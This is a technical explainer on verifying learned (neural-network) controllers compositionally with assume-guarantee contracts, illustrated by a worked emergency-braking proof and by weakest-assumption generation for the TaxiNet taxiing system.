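# Checking learned controllers against interface specifications with contracts and stubbed environments

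## The controller, its interface and its environment

A controller is the part of a machine that turns observations into commands. Examples range from a simple thermostat to a complicated aircraft autopilot. A learned controller, also called a policy, acquires its mapping from observations to commands through training, usually as a neural network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verification software, lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems as fields where such controllers have become common. Compositional verification is a family of methods for showing that a machine is safe without analysing it all at once. For a learned controller, this means writing a specification, checking the controller against it in isolation, and combining the result with similar results about the other parts to derive a claim about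 the machine.

Much of the research uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a test case. It takes seven inputs, including the distance and bearing of the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a version under study at the US Federal Aviation Administration in which 45 small neural networks choose the advisory.

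### The closed loop and its traces

Sensors measure the plant, the physical or software process that the controller acts on. The controller uses these measurements to compute a command, which changes the plant, and the sensors then measure it again. Engineers call this a closed loop because every output of the controller affects its next input. The environment is everything outside the component being checked. For a car's controller, that means the car itself, the road, the sensors and the other drivers. The interface is the list of values that cross the boundary between the component and its environment.

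A digital controller acts at fixed intervals, and each run of the control loop produces a trace, a time-ordered record of the values exchanged. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a verification framework for systems with learned parts, builds traces by alternating between a component and a simulator. The component computes its values from the current state of the environment, and the simulator computes the next state from those values, until the simulation ends. The components are deterministic but the simulator is not, so two runs from the same starting point can differ because another driver behaved differently.

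A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from aviation: two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. With □ for "always", d_h for the horizontal distance and d_v for the vertical one, the property reads

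□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100).

A single finite trace in which both distances are too small refutes the distance requirement. No finite trace can refute "the car eventually reaches its destination", because the car might still arrive later. Logicians call such requirements liveness properties. Adding a deadline turns one into a safety property. If the car has to arrive within 100 seconds, a 100-second trace is enough to show whether it did.

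### Proof, statistical testing and falsification

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the following notation to contrast ways of checking a property. Let M be the system, P the set of its possible parameter values (a car's mass, the grip of the road), I the set of possible inputs over time, and Φ(M, p, i) the behaviour of M for parameter values p and input i. A proof of the property ψ shows that Φ(M, p, i) satisfies ψ for every p in P and every i in I, whereas a test campaign shows this only for a finite selection of cases.

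Statistical testing makes something more of the finite selection by drawing it at random. The tester needs a probability distribution over disturbances x, such as gusts, sensor noise or the moves of other vehicles. Write f(x) for the trace that the disturbances produce. The quantity to estimate is then

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the trace violates ψ and 0 otherwise. The result takes the form "the property holds in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence". It holds for the distribution the tester chose. Corso and colleagues note that this distribution comes from expert knowledge or from data, and if real traffic differs from it the percentage no longer applies.

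Falsification is a directed search for one violation, an x such that f(x) ∉ ψ. An optimisation algorithm or a learned adversarial policy picks disturbances that bring the system progressively closer to failure. This usually finds rare failures far sooner than random sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that these searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave other possible failures unexplored.

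A search that finds no failure does not prove the system safe, because it did not cover all cases. Nor can the number of runs be converted into a failure probability, since the search did not draw them at random. Corso and colleagues write that testers deem a system safe once adequate exploration has found no failure, but this is a rule for deciding when to stop, and it depends entirely on what counts as "adequate".

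### White-box and black-box access

Which of these checks someone can run depends on their access to the component. With white-box access, they can inspect its code or weights and compute with them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) defines black-box access as being able to interact with the system only by passing inputs and observing outputs. Proof normally requires white-box access, but black-box access is enough for statistical testing and falsification.

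Having only black-box access is not unusual. Ships, cars and aircraft contain parts from many firms, and a supplier may have commercial reasons to hide how its part works. Sitorus and colleagues describe a routine arrangement in ship simulation, where each firm delivers its subsystem as a compiled model. The other firms can connect its inputs and outputs and run it, but cannot read the algorithm. A regulator may have similarly limited access. In an example from Vin and colleagues, the regulator requires that a car come no closer than x metres to the car in front in at least y% of cases, with confidence z. The manufacturer has to supply an argument that its car meets this standard, but the procedure does not require it to hand over the weights of a network.

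The owner of a large network may also be unable to prove much more about it than an outsider could, despite having access to every weight. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that verifying even simple neural networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm can explode in the worst case. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that analysts can verify some properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large and have to go through black-box validation. Verifiers have improved since then, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still report severe scaling problems for the large general-purpose models that developers now build into vehicles and robots.

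### Why engineers rarely verify the whole system at once

Even with full access, verifying the whole closed loop is usually infeasible. Grumberg and Long (1994) note that the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of processes running in parallel. Ten components with 100 states each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. Camera images make the number far larger. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate that there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Symbolic methods help considerably because they can handle many states at a time without listing them, but they are not enough to verify a car in traffic.

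Learned components add a second difficulty. Vin and colleagues point out that a small change to the system, such as a round of training or fine-tuning, can invalidate all earlier analysis. A result about the whole system holds for one particular set of weights, so a team that retrains its controller every month would have to repeat the whole analysis each time.

The compositional answer has three steps.

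1. Write a contract for each component. It states what the component may assume about its inputs and what its outputs must satisfy in return.
2. Check each component alone against its contract, by analysing its code or weights or by running it against stubs, which are simplified stand-ins for the rest of the system.
3. Combine the results. Each component's assumptions have to follow from what the other components guarantee or from stated facts about the outside world, and all the contracts together have to imply the property wanted of the system.

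If the controller changes and its contract does not, only the controller's own check needs repeating.

Sitorus and colleagues argue that checking parts alone provides limited evidence about the system, because failures can emerge from the interaction of subsystems that each function correctly. Corso and colleagues similarly conclude that validation must cover the combined system, because a requirement such as "the vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians" concerns the vehicle and the pedestrians together. This objection seems right when component tests are the only checks. The compositional method addresses it by writing the interactions into the assumptions. If two components both satisfy their contracts and the system still fails, then either the contracts never implied the system property, which a careful check of the combining step would have exposed, or an assumption about the outside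 world was false.

The value of the check therefore depends on the assumptions, and engineers cannot avoid making some. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, observe that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. No controller can keep a fast car from hitting an obstacle that first appears one metre ahead, so no controller can meet a specification that allows for such an obstacle. If an assumption is too generous to the controller, the controller passes its check but the real environment breaks the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call finding suitable assumptions and guarantees the main challenge of the approach, and typically a difficult manual process.

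Recent work on neural networks gives another reason to separate the controller from its environment. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares verifying a network in isolation with verifying it together with the dynamics of its plant. Closed-loop methods that encode the network as a mixed-integer optimisation problem do not scale to large networks. Specialised verifiers for isolated networks do not have this limitation, but they certify only a relation between the network's inputs and outputs. Verifying that the car stops in time also requires the plant's dynamics.

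### A braking example

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. The car can brake at 8 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, a learned controller receives an estimate of the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed, and outputs a brake command from no braking to full braking. Only the controller is learned; the distance sensor, speedometer and brakes are conventional.

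At each step, the controller receives a speed reading and a distance estimate and outputs a braking command. The interface specification may mention only these three values. It assumes that both readings arrive on time, that the speed is between zero and 20 m/s, that the first distance estimate leaves enough room to stop, and that later estimates shrink roughly as fast as the speed implies. If these assumptions hold, the controller must command full braking whenever the estimated distance is so short, at the current speed, that waiting for another reading would be unsafe.

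This specification does not mention collisions because the controller never observes the true distance. If the sensor reports 60 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away, a controller that does not brake can satisfy its contract even though the car crashes. The accuracy of the estimate belongs in the sensor's contract, and the deceleration of 8 m/s² belongs in the brakes' contract. Vin and colleagues divide their emergency-braking system in the same way. Their perception system must report the distance to within a given error, their control system must brake fully below a danger threshold that depends on speed, and their actuator must then slow the car by a given amount.

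### History, and which component is learned

Tsay (2000), in *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, traces the assume-guarantee style of specification to the early 1980s, when Misra and Chandy, Jones, and Lamport generalised the pre- and postconditions of sequential programs to programs that run side by side. Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer (2002), in *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs*, add that Misra and Chandy's rule was for systems that pass messages and Jones's for programs that share memory. In the 1990s researchers combined the idea with model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state of a finite model. A software unit taken out of its program cannot run by itself, so in 1999 Păsăreanu, Dwyer and Huth, in *Assume-Guarantee Model Checking of Software*, generated its surroundings automatically from written assumptions. These surroundings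 consisted of drivers, which call the unit's operations, and stubs, which replace the operations that the unit itself calls. A controller in a loop needs a single stand-in that does both, supplying its observations and receiving its commands, and the whole stand-in can be called a stub. In 2018 Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed contracts for systems that contain neural networks. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia had already published a compositional framework for such systems, but it served to find failures, and Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu considered it unclear how it could yield guarantees.

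In much of this literature, the controller is conventional rather than learned. The main example in the 2018 paper is an emergency-braking system in which a network classifies the colour of a traffic light from camera images and a conventional braking system acts on the result. Of the paper's examples, only ACAS Xu has a network that issues the advisories itself. Vin and colleagues use no neural network in their experiment. Their controller is a standard feedback formula followed by a safety filter, for which they supply a machine-checked proof, and their simulated camera adds a little random noise to the true distance. The experiment is good evidence about how to combine component results, but it provides almost no evidence about how to check a learned controller.

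Checking a perception network's output requires knowing the true state of the world, such as the colour of a traffic light, and many perception tasks have no agreed formal definition of a correct answer. A controller's specification relates its outputs to its inputs, so a log of both is enough to detect a violation. But a controller's commands also affect what it observes next, so a test on recorded inputs can miss situations that arise only from the controller's own mistakes.

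In the architecture of Zheng and colleagues, foundation models help with perception and planning but do not directly control the vehicle. *Closing the Loop*, by contrast, takes the network as the controller and assumes that the analyst has its weights. In the ship experiments of Sitorus and colleagues, the learned policy is part of the environment, where it steers the other ships to try to provoke a collision. The collision-avoidance system under test is a compiled unit that the testers can swap for another.

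## Assume-guarantee contracts and how they combine

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) compares a contract to a component's datasheet. When a contract's assumption and guarantee are both sets of traces, checking whether components fit together means checking whether one set contains another. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general theory. The definitions below are those that *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) uses for a program that computes with contracts.

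### Contracts as sets of traces

Let B be the set of all conceivable traces over the variables of the system. In the braking example, each trace gives the true distance, the estimated distance, the speed and the brake command at every step. A component M is the set of traces that it allows. The controller, for instance, restricts how the command follows from the readings and leaves everything else open. A property P is also a set of traces, and M satisfies P if M ⊆ P. Two components running together allow only the traces that both allow:

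M₁ ∥ M₂ = M₁ ∩ M₂.

A contract C = (A, G) is a pair of properties. Its environments are the components E with E ⊆ A. A component M implements the contract if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every such environment. The largest environment is A itself, so the condition simplifies to

M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A is the set of traces outside A. In every trace of M, then, either the assumption fails or the guarantee holds, which is the logical implication A ⇒ G.

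Refinement says when one contract can replace another:

C ≤ C′ if and only if A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′.

A contract C refines a contract C′ if C accepts every environment that C′ accepts and every implementation of C also implements C′. Suppose a specification assumes speeds up to 20 m/s and requires full braking once the distance estimate is 29 m or less. A supplier offers a controller that brakes fully once the estimate is 35 m or less, at any speed up to 25 m/s. The supplier's contract refines the specification, so the team can install the controller without changing the rest of the safety argument.

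The formula for parallel composition is longer:

C ∥ C′ = ((A ∩ A′) ∪ (A ∩ ¬G) ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′), (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ (G′ ∪ ¬A′)).

The composite guarantees that both components meet their contracts. Its assumption begins with A ∩ A′, the traces in which both assumptions hold. The remaining terms add traces in which a component's assumption holds but its guarantee fails. The composite's assumption can include these traces because no correct implementation produces them. One component's guarantee can therefore satisfy part of the other's assumption.

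Incer and colleagues illustrate the formula with two buffers in series. The first assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees an output o ≤ i. The second assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. Since the first buffer guarantees o ≤ i, requiring i ≤ 1 satisfies both assumptions. The pair's contract is therefore "if i ≤ 1, then o′ ≤ i", which omits the internal value o.

### The basic proof rule

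Proofs about components usually come in triples. Păsăreanu, in *Automated Compositional Verification*, a set of lecture slides, defines ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

These premises imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, where "true" means that nothing is assumed. The second premise gives M₂ ⊆ A, which discharges the assumption in the first, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P.

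In one of Păsăreanu's examples from spacecraft software, the assumption is that a docking manoeuvre starts only if the craft has already jettisoned its launch abort system. An engineer can check the docking software under this assumption, then separately check that the software sequencing the flight phases enforces it. Programs can also construct a suitable assumption automatically.

### Why feedback needs induction

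The basic rule requires some component that satisfies A unconditionally, and a closed loop often has none. For example, the braking controller relies on readings that depend on its own earlier commands. Showing that M₁ satisfies G₁ if G₂ holds, and that M₂ satisfies G₂ if G₁ holds, does not by itself prove that both hold, because the argument is circular.

This argument is invalid in ordinary logic, because "G₁ implies G₂" and "G₂ implies G₁" are both true when G₁ and G₂ are both false. Suppose M₁ sets x equal to y, and M₂ sets y equal to x in the same step. M₁'s contract assumes that y is always 0 and guarantees that x is always 0. M₂'s contract assumes that x is always 0 and guarantees that y is always 0. Each component meets its contract, but together they require only that x = y, so they also allow a trace in which both values are always 1.

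A delay changes the result. Suppose each component copies the value that the other had one step earlier, and both values start at 0. Then both are 0 at step 1, hence at step 2, and so on. Păsăreanu marks the plain circular rule as unsound and gives a sound version, due to Misra and Chandy, that replaces implication with induction over time:

- G₁ and G₂ hold at step 0.
- For every k, if G₂ has held up to step k, then M₁ satisfies G₁ up to step k + 1.
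- For every k, if G₁ has held up to step k, then M₂ satisfies G₂ up to step k + 1.

If a trace of the combined system violated a guarantee, there would be a first step where this happened. It could not be step 0. If it were a later step, both guarantees would have held at every earlier step, so the premises rule out a violation there too.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build the delay into the type of component. They treat Moore machines, whose output depends on the stored state and not on the input of the same step. Let φ mark the safe states, α the acceptable inputs and γ the acceptable outputs. Let u(s, i) be the next state after state s and input i, and v(s) the output in state s. The machine then has to meet two conditions:

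φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)) and φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

In each machine, a safe state produces an acceptable output, and an acceptable input takes a safe state to another safe state. Such machines can be connected in any pattern, including feedback, as long as their guarantees and the assumption about outside inputs together imply every machine's input assumption. A car behaves like a Moore machine because its current position does not depend on the current brake command, whereas a neural network without memory does not because it responds to each reading immediately. The induction still works if every loop contains at least one delayed component, such as the car.

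No delay makes circular reasoning sound for liveness guarantees, which require something to happen eventually. For example, two programs might each send a message only after receiving one. Each contract assumes that the other program eventually sends a message and guarantees that its own program does too. Both programs meet their contracts, but when they run together, neither ever sends a message. Induction fails here because it needs a first step at which a guarantee breaks, and a liveness guarantee has no such step.

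Adding a deadline fixes this problem. Suppose both contracts use the condition "sends by step 10". Neither assumption can have failed by step 9, because the deadline hasn't passed. The inductive premise therefore requires each program to send by step 10 whatever the other does. A program that waits for the other fails its own check, before anyone connects the two.

Designers can also avoid circular dependence. In the emergency-braking model of Narter and colleagues, a supervisor issues speed commands to a car. The car's contract assumes that the supervisor commands motion infinitely often, and the supervisor guarantees this. The car guarantees nothing of that form in return, so the dependence goes one way and the basic rule applies.

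### The braking example in full

The car in the running example needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop from 20 m/s when braking at 8 m/s². The distance estimate may be wrong by up to 2 m, and the car covers up to 2 m between readings. The controller must therefore brake fully once the estimate is 29 m or less, and keep braking fully until the car stops.

At step k, d_k is the true distance, v_k is the speed, e_k is the distance estimate, s_k is the speed reading and u_k is the brake command, with u_k = 1 for full braking. The contract in the last row of the table covers the car's motion as well as the brakes.

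| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | d_k > 0: the car has not reached the obstacle | e_k is within 2 m of d_k, and s_k = v_k |
| Controller | s_k is between 0 and 20 m/s; e_0 > 29 m; between readings, the estimate falls by at most 6 m and rises by at most 4 m | From the first step with e_k ≤ 29 m, u_k = 1 until s_k = 0 |
| Brakes | A valid command arrives at every step | The speed stays between 0 and 20 m/s; under full braking it falls by at least 8 m/s every second until the car stops, and the car then stays still |

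The limits of 6 m and 4 m come from the other two contracts. The car moves forward by 0 to 2 m per step, and each of the two estimates can be up to 2 m too high or too low. The last two conditions are about the outside world: the obstacle does not move, and the car starts more than 31 m away from it. The first estimate is therefore above 29 m, as the controller's contract assumes.

The proof shows by induction that one of two conditions holds at every step k:

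- **(a)** Every estimate so far has been above 29 m, and d_k > 27 m.
- **(b)** Full braking is under way, and d_k > v_k²/16, the distance that the car still needs to stop.

Both conditions imply d_k > 0. At step 0, condition (a) holds because d_0 > 31 m.

Suppose (a) holds at step k. In the next 0.1 seconds the car covers at most 2 m, so d_{k+1} > 25 m. The car has not reached the obstacle, so the sensors still meet their guarantee. If the new estimate is above 29 m, the true distance is above 27 m and (a) holds again. If the new estimate is 29 m or less, the controller brakes fully. The car needs at most 25 m to stop and has more than that, so (b) holds.

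Suppose instead that (b) holds at step k. Under a deceleration of at least 8 m/s², the car travels at most (v_k² − v_{k+1}²)/16 before the next step. Subtracting this from the distance gives

d_{k+1} > v_k²/16 − (v_k² − v_{k+1}²)/16 = v_{k+1}²/16,

which is (b) again. Once the car has stopped it stays where it is, still short of the obstacle. Between steps the car only moves forward, so it cannot touch the obstacle between two steps and be clear of it at the next.

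The reasoning is circular. The sensors are accurate while the car has not crashed, the controller brakes because the sensors are accurate, and the braking prevents a crash. This reasoning is sound because a command at step k changes the distance only after step k.

The lowest safe threshold is 29 m. At 28 m, the worst case leaves 24 m for a stop that takes 25 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. If the brakes responded one step late, the car would cover another 2 m first, and the threshold would have to be 31 m. The contract for a better sensor with an error of 1 m refines the old one, so the proof still holds without changes.

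The proof uses only the fact that the controller meets its contract, so it applies equally to a single line of code and to a large network that nobody can inspect. Access to the weights matters only for showing that the controller meets the contract.

### Contracts that are met and still useless

Every component meets a contract whose assumption never holds. If A is empty, then ¬A is the whole of B, and M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A is true for any M. An outright contradiction in the assumption is easy to spot. A more likely mistake is to assume that the distance estimate falls at each step by exactly 0.1 seconds times the speed reading. Any sensor noise breaks this assumption, so a controller that never brakes would satisfy the contract in practically every real run, and a test campaign would report no violations. The test report should therefore include how many runs satisfied the assumption.

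The same problem arises in designing tests. *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing*, a thesis chapter on tests for autonomous vehicles, specifies the behaviour of the other road users as a contract with assumptions about the vehicle under test. The search for a test strategy discards any strategy that satisfies this contract only by violating its assumptions, because such a strategy would give the vehicle no chance to satisfy its own specification.

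No real sensor can guarantee an exact decrease, so a contract that assumes one has an assumption that nothing can discharge. Combining the contracts normally exposes this problem, but only if someone includes the real sensor's contract.

The plain implication can also give the wrong verdict in a closed loop, because a controller influences its own later inputs. Suppose the controller fails to brake at step 50 and the speed reading rises above 20 m/s at step 60. The whole trace then lies outside A, so it counts as correct under the plain implication. Under the inductive version, the failure at step 50 is a violation regardless of what happens later, because the assumption had held up to step 49. If the controller also operated the accelerator, it could break the speed assumption first and then fail to brake without violating the inductive version, so the speed limit would belong among its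 guarantees.

A contract's guarantee can also be too weak to ensure the system property, even when its assumption is reasonable. Suppose the controller has to brake fully only once the estimated distance is 10 m or less. A controller might pass every test of this requirement, or even be proved to meet it, but the car would still hit the obstacle at √(400 − 160), or about 15.5 m/s, even with a perfect sensor and no delay. Work on the controller alone cannot reveal this problem, so it has to be found in the refinement check, which determines whether the composition of all the component contracts refines the contract wanted of the system.

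A controller that brakes fully at every step satisfies the 29 m contract, so the contract does not ensure that the car ever moves. Narter and colleagues therefore also require the supervisor to return to its moving mode infinitely often. This guarantee needs an assumption about traffic. The study from which they adapted the example assumed that urgent conditions are absent infinitely often and that warning conditions are absent infinitely often. Under those assumptions, the two conditions could still alternate forever and keep the car from moving, so Narter and colleagues instead assume that both are absent at the same time infinitely often.

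### What tools compute and where they stop

Pacti takes contracts with named inputs and outputs, whose assumptions may mention only inputs. Its first version handles linear inequalities, and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) still lists these as the only supported constraints. The exact composition formula produces long expressions with many internal variables. Pacti eliminates these variables and returns a somewhat looser contract, which may assume more or guarantee less than the exact one. Any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the looser one, so the looser contract is safe to use. For refinement, Pacti must check whether one polyhedron lies inside another, which linear programming can do.

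The program also computes the quotient, the contract of a missing component:

C / C′ = (A ∩ (¬A′ ∪ G′), (A′ ∩ G) ∪ ¬A ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′)).

C is the contract the system should satisfy, and C′ is the contract of the existing part. In an example from Incer and colleagues, the system must keep its output o′ ≤ 2i + 1 for inputs i ≤ 1, and the existing part guarantees that its output o ≤ 2i for i ≤ 2. Pacti computes that the missing part may assume o ≤ 2 and must guarantee o′ ≤ o + 1.

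Pacti returns an error when two components drive each other's inputs and their assumptions constrain those inputs. It could therefore combine the sensors and controller in the braking example, but adding the brakes would cause an error. An engineer can get around this by giving each variable a separate name at every step, which unrolls the feedback loop into a chain, but the result then covers only the steps in that chain. Linear inequalities also cannot express d_k > v_k²/16 exactly, although straight segments can approximate it.

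Narter and colleagues extend Pacti to temporal contracts written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic. A GR(1) formula combines conditions on the start, conditions that always hold and conditions that recur infinitely often. Earlier tools such as OCRA, AGREE and CHASE check temporal contracts that a designer supplies. Narter and colleagues know of no earlier tool that could compute the temporal contract of a composition, or of a missing component, using only its interface variables.

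Eliminating an internal variable exactly can produce a formula outside GR(1), so their method accepts a stricter assumption or a weaker guarantee to keep the result in GR(1). In one of their small examples, an exact condition exists, but the method returns "false" because it does not look back to the preceding step. If that result becomes the assumption of a composite contract, the contract is sound but vacuous. Run time can also grow quickly with the number of variables eliminated. On one family of problems with Boolean variables, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six, and exceeded 600 seconds for eight. With real-valued variables and linear constraints, it stayed below 0.8 seconds for up to eight. Their emergency-braking model is a chain, not a closed loop, because the obstacle distance is an external input and no contract relates it to the car's past speed.

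*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) automates the induction for linear discrete-time systems. Its assumptions restrict the input signal, and its guarantees relate input and output through linear inequalities over consecutive steps. A linear program searches for the worst violation of the guarantee at the next step, given that the dynamics and the assumption hold and the guarantee has held so far. If it finds none, the induction step is proved. The number of programs to solve is one more than the number of consecutive outputs needed to reconstruct the observable part of the system's state.

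They apply this to a car that must keep a headway of at least 2 seconds behind another. The leader may brake or accelerate at up to 9.8 m/s², and the follower obeys a linear control law. Solving two linear programs proves the contract, with a margin of 0.2 m after each step. The margin is easy to confirm by hand because the control law cancels every other term, leaving the headway times the step length, 2 × 0.1. This works partly because the model doesn't limit the follower's braking. At the minimum headway, a follower at 30 m/s behind a stopped leader would have to brake at 16 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can brake. Adding a realistic limit would make the system nonlinear, and the method would no longer apply.

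The method also covers only components in series, and it can fail to verify a correct system because it allows for internal states that the system never reaches. The check that a component satisfies its contract does not apply to most neural networks, because they are nonlinear. The refinement check of Sharf and colleagues still applies, because its two linear programs compare the inequalities of two contracts and do not take a component as input.

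## Deriving the interface specification from the rest of the system

The 29 m threshold in the braking controller's contract came from a hand calculation that used no facts about the controller itself. For larger systems, a program can do this calculation. Given the property the system must have and models of every component except the learned one, it computes the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the learned component that ensures the whole system has that property.

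Let M be the model of the other components, P a safety property and Σ the set of signals through which the assumption may describe the missing component. The weakest assumption A_w is the one for which every possible component N satisfies

M ∥ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A_w,

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and M hides all signals outside Σ. The "if" makes A_w strong enough to ensure safety, and the "only if" means that it excludes no component that would have been safe. Nobody has to inspect the learned component for this, or even run it. The other components, however, need models that a program can analyse.

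### The algorithm

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, gave an algorithm for finite-state software. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted it to TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. Its learned part is a 24-layer perception network that estimates the cross-track error (the plane's distance from the centre line) and the heading error (its angle to the line) from a camera image. A conventional controller then commands a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The plane must keep its cross-track error within 8 m and its heading error within 35 degrees.

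The missing component is the camera and network together, and M consists of the controller and the plane's dynamics. Both parts of M are labelled transition systems, which are finite sets of states with moves between them, each labelled with a signal. The coarsest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right). The estimates can take any of the nine combinations of position and heading at any time, however wrong. The model never reaches an error when the estimates are perfect, so any error it reaches comes from perception.

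The algorithm has five steps.

1. Compose M with the complement of the property, an automaton that enters a special error state as soon as a trace violates P. Then hide every signal outside Σ, such as the steering commands.
2. Propagate the error backwards. A state becomes an error state if the system can go from there to the error through moves that the missing component cannot prevent. In TaxiNet these are the hidden moves and the changes in the plane's true state, which perception reads but does not choose. Propagation stops at the estimates, because a different estimate could have avoided the error.
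3. Determinise the result. With some signals hidden, one visible sequence can lead to several states, so the algorithm groups those states into a set. If any member of the set is an error state, the whole set counts as an error.
4. Complete the automaton. Some signals never occur in some states, and the algorithm sends these to a "sink" state where it allows everything. They need no restriction because M never takes part in them.
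5. Remove the error state and all moves into it. The remaining automaton is the weakest assumption.

The 2002 version can also stop early. If the error state is unreachable after the first step, the property holds whatever the missing component does. If the initial state becomes an error state in the second step, no component can make the system safe. The third step takes the most computation, which in the worst case is exponential in the number of states.

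Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried the algorithm on control software for a Mars rover, where it generated a 12-state assumption from a 426-state model. They had expected the assumption to require other threads to take a lock before using a shared variable. The computed assumption was weaker because it reflected which values those threads could read while they held the lock. People who write such assumptions by hand may well make them stricter than the system needs.

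### The TaxiNet specifications

If Σ contains only the estimates, the assumption derived from the coarsest TaxiNet model has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and dynamics. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and dynamics, and the computation takes about 82 seconds on a laptop.

The assumptions are small because the estimates determine where the plane is. The modelled plane always starts at the centre with a straight heading, the estimates determine the commands, and each command moves the plane in exactly one way. The assumption therefore needs only one state for each combination of position and heading that the plane can reach. The coarsest model has 9 combinations, and the plane can never reach 2 of them, so 7 states remain. The finest grid has 303 combinations, again with 2 unreachable, so 301 remain.

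If Σ also contains the plane's true state, Păsăreanu and colleagues can extract local specifications, which list the acceptable estimates for each true state. One of them reads

(cte\* = 2 ∧ he\* = 2) ⇒ (cte = 1 ∧ he = 2) ∨ (cte = 2 ∧ he = 0) ∨ (cte = 2 ∧ he = 2),

where cte is the cross-track error, he is the heading error and the stars mark true values. In words: suppose the plane is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network may then report the truth. It may also report the correct position with a roughly straight heading, or the correct heading with a position near the centre. The last two estimates are wrong, but the controller turns left in all three cases, and a left turn is the only command that avoids an error.

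The specification is looser where the plane has more room. When the plane is on the right but heading straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable. One of these wrongly places the plane left of the centre line, heading right. The controller responds by going straight, which is safe.

This tolerance greatly raises the network's score. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images, treating errors in position and heading as independent. For a plane on the right and heading right, these rates imply that the network's estimate is exactly correct about 31% of the time and meets the local specification about 74% of the time. The network still violates the specification in about a quarter of cases, so the assumption is far from discharged.

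A perception system that met every local specification would satisfy the weakest assumption, and the modelled system would then be safe by the proof rule. Local specifications can be stricter than the assumption because they don't depend on what happened earlier. But a tester can check them on single labelled images, whereas the assumption concerns whole sequences.

### Choosing the visible signals

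Removing a signal from Σ can make the assumption stricter but never weaker, because the missing component then has to be safe in every state that fits the remaining signals. In TaxiNet, leaving out the true state doesn't make the assumption stricter, because the estimates already determine the modelled plane's position. They do so only because the plane starts from a fixed point and the model has no disturbances such as wind.

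Suppose instead that the plane might start either at the right edge heading right or at the left edge heading left. The first case requires a left turn and the second a right turn. No estimate makes the controller turn correctly in both cases, so the assumption over estimates alone is empty. A good network could still keep the plane safe, because it receives images and could output the true state. The empty assumption means only that no condition on the estimates alone can ensure safety. The engineer then has to add a signal to Σ, such as a position from another sensor.

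An assumption can also be useless without being empty, for example if it requires the environment to hold a lock forever. Giannakopoulou and colleagues take such a case as a sign that the component under analysis is itself faulty.

### What the grid leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the finite model. In the coarsest model, any heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line counts as straight, and a plane with a straight heading and no turn command stays in its band forever. A real plane pointing 11 degrees to the right drifts about 1.9 m sideways for every 10 m it travels, and crosses the 5.4 m centre band in less than 30 m. In the model, a turn away from a straight heading shifts the plane by exactly one position, which is about 5 m on the coarsest grid and 16 cm on the finest. A turn back to straight does not shift it.

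The result applies to a real plane only if the model includes every movement the plane can make. This usually means several possible next states for each command, but the published model has only one. Adding the others would enlarge the sets in the determinisation step and could well leave the estimates-only assumption empty.

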